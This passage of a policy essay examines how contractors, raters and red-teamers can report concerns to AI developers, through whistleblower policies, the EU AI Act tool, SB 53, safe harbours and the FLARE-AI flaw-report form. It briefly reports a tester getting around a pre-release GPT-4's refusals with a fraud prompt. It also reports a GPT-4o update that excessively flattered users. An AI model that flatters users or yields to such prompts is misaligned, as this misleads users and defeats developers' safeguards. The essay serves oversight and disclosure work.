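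The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations in 2026 had the current policy, but a footnote makes it harder to use. In it, OpenAI tells members of the extended workforce to go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The footnote is in the section on misconduct, so it may not apply to safety concerns, but a contractor could easily miss that. A contractor worried that users did not know people were reading their chats might then report the concern to a supplier such as Mercor, which has no control over what OpenAI tells its users.

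OpenAI also promises not to punish people for reporting to outside authorities, and lists Congress as one. The promise would therefore cover a rater who wrote a letter like Stackhouse's, but about ChatGPT. However, it was the supplier, Appen, that dismissed Stackhouse, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's promise would stop a supplier from doing the same. The promise generally does not cover reports to the press, and the policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct.

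### Google, Anthropic and Meta

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), both employees and Google's extended workforce can use the reporting channels in its code of conduct. These channels could have helped the contractor who objected to the Gemini rule on skipping, because Google had written the rule and could change it. They would also have suited Stackhouse's concern about deadlines, but not his complaint about pay.

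It is unclear whether Google's raters had this route in 2023 or 2024, or whether anyone told them about it. The raters Alba interviewed in 2023 knew only of the comments box. Google would also need to clarify whether "extended workforce" includes workers from a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic.

Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said in survey answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its policies protect contractors and suppliers with access to its systems. It also said that it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives a final outcome within 90, and lets people go to regulators if it misses its deadlines. Those are better terms than OpenAI offers for a safety concern. But contractors have fewer channels than employees, and the survey asked about policies for staff working on frontier AI, so the answers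 may not apply to a Gemini rater. Most of the policies are internal, so a rater cannot check whether they do.

Anthropic told the institute that its policy, then unpublished, protected a similarly broad group, including contractors, academic partners and suppliers. It has since published a narrower policy on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, notes that Anthropic wrote this policy specifically for employees and board members. An invited red-teamer who learned that Anthropic had skipped a required test would have a concern that fits the policy's subject, but a rater who objected to a scoring guideline probably would not.

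None of these policies would have helped the annotators in Nairobi, who were labelling Meta's footage. Meta's code of conduct has reporting channels for employees and mentions a separate whistleblower policy, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy of it.

Promises in a company policy may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that internal policies do not create legal rights unless they explicitly say so. An outsider with no employment contract has even less to rely on than an employee. AIWI also cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under American federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably complain internally first, so this figure does not show that going to a newspaper is safer.

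### Suppliers' hotlines

A supplier's hotline can address problems the supplier controls. Appen could have changed how it locked out slow raters, if that was its own system, and Sama could have let annotators refuse intimate footage. But GlobalLogic could not have restored the old rule on skipping, and Sama could not have fixed Meta's privacy filter. At best, the two companies could have passed these concerns on to the developers.

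These hotlines also tend not to be independent, because they belong to the person's employer or the employer's owner, as Levario found when he complained to Hitachi. It is unclear whether Appen in 2023 or Sama in 2026 had any hotline for concerns about the product.

### The EU whistleblower tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, launched its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* at the end of November 2025, too late for every case except those involving Meta's glasses and ChatGPT. The tool is for people "professionally connected" to developers of general-purpose models or of other systems the office supervises. That includes contractors (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People using the tool can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox.

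The tool is more independent than anything a developer runs, but it accepts only reports of suspected AI Act breaches. The annotators' main concern was privacy, which data protection regulators handle. The Gemini rule on skipping might have made ratings worse without breaching the Act. The tool would better suit someone in Labenz's position who believed a developer was about to release a powerful model without the safety measures the Act requires.

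An unpaid tester might not count as professionally connected. People without a professional connection can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but they must give their name and contact details.

### Whom the law protects

California's recent AI law, SB 53, would not have protected the outsiders in any of the six cases. Section 1107, which it added to the state's Labor Code, defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text on FindLaw. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that evaluation groups are not protected either. European law covers more people, including contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and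 volunteers, according to OpenAI's policy, which summarises Article 4 of Directive 2019/1937. Those protections were due to cover reports about the AI Act from August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

### Safe harbours for people who test models

Developers also invite outsiders to report technical faults. OpenAI offers rewards for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", and Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to promptly evaluate any potential vulnerability that someone reports responsibly. But a person who makes a model misbehave in order to report it may break the developer's terms of service.

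*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Longpre, Kapoor and their colleagues had also seen other researchers share findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they were allowed to publish. Labenz did much the same when he consulted his friends.

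The paper proposes two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith, for example under laws against hacking or bypassing copy protection. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore access if it suspended someone wrongly. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the only judge of whether someone had acted in good faith.

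The safe harbour proposal is for models that are already public. It would have protected Labenz when he retested his fraud prompt on GPT-4 after its launch, but not when he was on the red team. It would not have protected the Sora artists, who gave strangers access to an unreleased model. Raters would have gained little, because a safe harbour protects accounts and they were worried about losing their jobs.

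Developers have only partly adopted the idea. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, though the researchers thought its scope was still ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that organisations can use.

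### What a flaw report contains

Longpre and another group of researchers expanded the proposal in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they recommended a standard report form, safe harbours, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to pass reports between companies and keep a public record of what developers did about them. Longpre said people currently either email a flaw to the developer, "never to be seen again", or post it on social media.

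In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a version of the form. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Developers told them that reports often lacked basic information, such as which version of a model the person had used and whether they had reached it through a website or another company's product.

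A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI replaces the form with advice on contacting the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else fills in at least six fields, and up to about 30 if they want to give more detail about the system, the flaw and its effects.

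The person can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the site's server, or choose who receives it, including developers, government security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The choice of recipients matters because a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's.

Most of the delivery system is unfinished. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the demonstration version in July. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

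### Which concerns fit on the form

Labenz's fraud test suits a flaw report because he could name the model, copy the prompt and the answer, and identify the rule the answer broke. An engineer could run the same prompt to see whether it still worked. But Labenz had already reported the flaw in OpenAI's own format, so a better form would not have made the company fix it. A public record of the report might have put more pressure on OpenAI to fix the flaw or explain why it had not.

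His doubt about OpenAI's plans would not fit a security report because it concerned a model that did not exist yet, so there was no version to name and nothing for an engineer to reproduce. A security team would probably close the report, and by its own standards it would be right to.

The Gemini rule on skipping is a less obvious fit for FLARE-AI. FLARE-AI accepts reports of hazards, which Longpre and colleagues define as conditions that may lead to a harmful incident, and a rule that has non-experts judge medical answers could qualify. But the rater would have few, if any, faulty answers to attach. The report would also need to reach whoever writes the guidelines, not an engineer who repairs refusals. Sending it to several companies and a public database would disclose Google's confidential instructions.

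### When reaching the right people is not enough

The people in charge can hear a concern and still not act on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users excessively. The company said the following month that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was off. It had released the update anyway because its other results, including tests with users, looked good. It withdrew the update within days.

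These testers worked inside OpenAI. Unlike any of the outsiders, they did not need to find a contact or worry about a supplier, and the people deciding on the release knew what they thought. OpenAI overruled them because the numbers seemed more reliable than a feeling. An outside tester with a perfect channel could have been overruled for the same reason. The channel would have been more useful if OpenAI had also needed to give a written reason for overruling the testers, because someone might then have noticed that no test measured what worried the testers.

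A concern at Sama had the opposite result. In early 2022, before it worked on Meta's glasses, Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. Sama told TIME for a January 2023 report that its East African staff had raised concerns about the project with executives, who ended it. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication about some of the images.

Sama's executives could act on this concern because the company could refuse the work, and they had a strong reason to because some of the material was illegal. A rater at GlobalLogic who was worried about Gemini's medical answers would have had neither advantage. This account comes from Sama, which had an interest in appearing to have responded quickly. TIME reported that some workers lost their jobs or moved to lower-paid projects when Sama ended its work for OpenAI, so the channel worked but did not protect everyone's income.

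### The developers' objections

A tester can write to the developer without disclosing any secrets, and the developer controls what its reply reveals. Developers have good reasons not to tell every outsider their plans. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of an unreleased model, and OpenAI argues that leaked trade secrets could also harm national security. But Labenz had asked for reassurance, not technical details.

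Another objection is that there would be too many reports to handle. Some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors. If one in a hundred sent a concern each month and each concern took an hour to read and sort, the work would take 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. If one in ten did so, it would take about six full-time staff. These figures are illustrative, and investigating a serious concern could take far longer than an hour. But many reports would be about the same rule, so the developer could investigate them together and send everyone the same reply.

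The objection that most outsiders see only part of the picture is harder to answer. OpenAI's policy similarly notes that employees' safety concerns can take a lot of context to evaluate. Labenz was partly wrong about OpenAI because he lacked context, and a rater may not know that someone else checks medical answers. A developer that acted on every such concern would make some bad decisions. But people with a partial view can still notice something that those in charge have missed. If they are mistaken, someone with the full picture can often explain why, but they are left to guess if the developer refuses to reply.

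### A minimum design

A developer could meet the five tests without building anything elaborate:

- Every tester's agreement and every rater's task page names a contact at the developer who does not run the project. The confidentiality terms allow the person to write to that contact.
- The person answers three questions: what they saw, what harm they expect and what they want someone to decide. They do not have to name a model version or attach a prompt.
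- The contact acknowledges the report within two working days. Within 30 days, someone who can change the model, the release or the guideline sends a decision with reasons.
- A person who disagrees can ask once for a second review, by the board's safety committee or an outside reviewer who took no part in the decision.
- The developer does not end a tester's access for raising the concern, and its contracts forbid suppliers to punish raters for doing so. If the person loses work or access within six months, the second reviewer checks the reason.

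Parts of this already exist. OpenAI uses the same two-day and 30-day targets for misconduct reports. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send monthly updates to employees who use their internal channels and to report to the board every quarter, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The main changes would be to give outsiders similar treatment and to make suppliers respect it.

Labenz would have had less reason to describe GPT-4 to his friends if he had known whom to ask at OpenAI. But the design would not settle the Sora artists' demand for pay, stop a developer from making a bad decision, or protect someone who leaked a model.

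### A GPT-4 concern from submission to reply

If Labenz had used this route in the autumn of 2022, after he got around the "safety" version's refusals, he could have sent his screenshots and asked how well the safeguards had to work before OpenAI released GPT-4, and whether there was a plan for controlling the model after that.

The contact acknowledges the report within two days and sends the screenshots to engineers as a flaw report and the two questions to the executive who will approve the release. Because the red-team staff had failed to reproduce his result, the contact also asks someone outside that team to try his exact wording.

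By day 30, the executive could tell him that OpenAI had reproduced the failure, would not release that version and would run his prompts again before launch. For the next model, the executive could name the group responsible for the plan and the date the board would review it, without describing the plan. If there was no plan, the executive would have to say so.

Labenz might find this too vague and ask for a second review. The reviewer would have to try the model and speak to both Labenz and the staff.

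### A Gemini concern from submission to reply

Suppose that in December 2024 a GlobalLogic rater objects to the rule on skipping. The rater follows a link on the task page, quotes the rule, and explains that they have just scored an answer about a heart condition they know nothing about. They ask Google to let raters skip medical questions again, and they leave out any private information from the task.

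The report goes to a contact at Google, who does not give the rater's name to GlobalLogic. The contact finds that 40 other raters have made the same objection and sends all the reports together to the person in charge of the guidelines. That person checks what Google does with the expertise notes and asks doctors to recheck a sample of the answers.

If Google already ignores accuracy scores that come with a note, it can tell the raters so, and most of their concern disappears. If it counts those scores, it can stop counting them, send the answers to specialists or bring back the old rule. Either way, it posts the reply where every rater on the project can see it, including those who were afraid to ask.

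Google might also keep the rule and count the scores, perhaps because the doctors found few serious mistakes. It would then tell the raters that result, and any of the 41 could ask for a second review. Repeating that ratings do not directly affect the model would not be enough, because the raters had asked who was checking the medical content.
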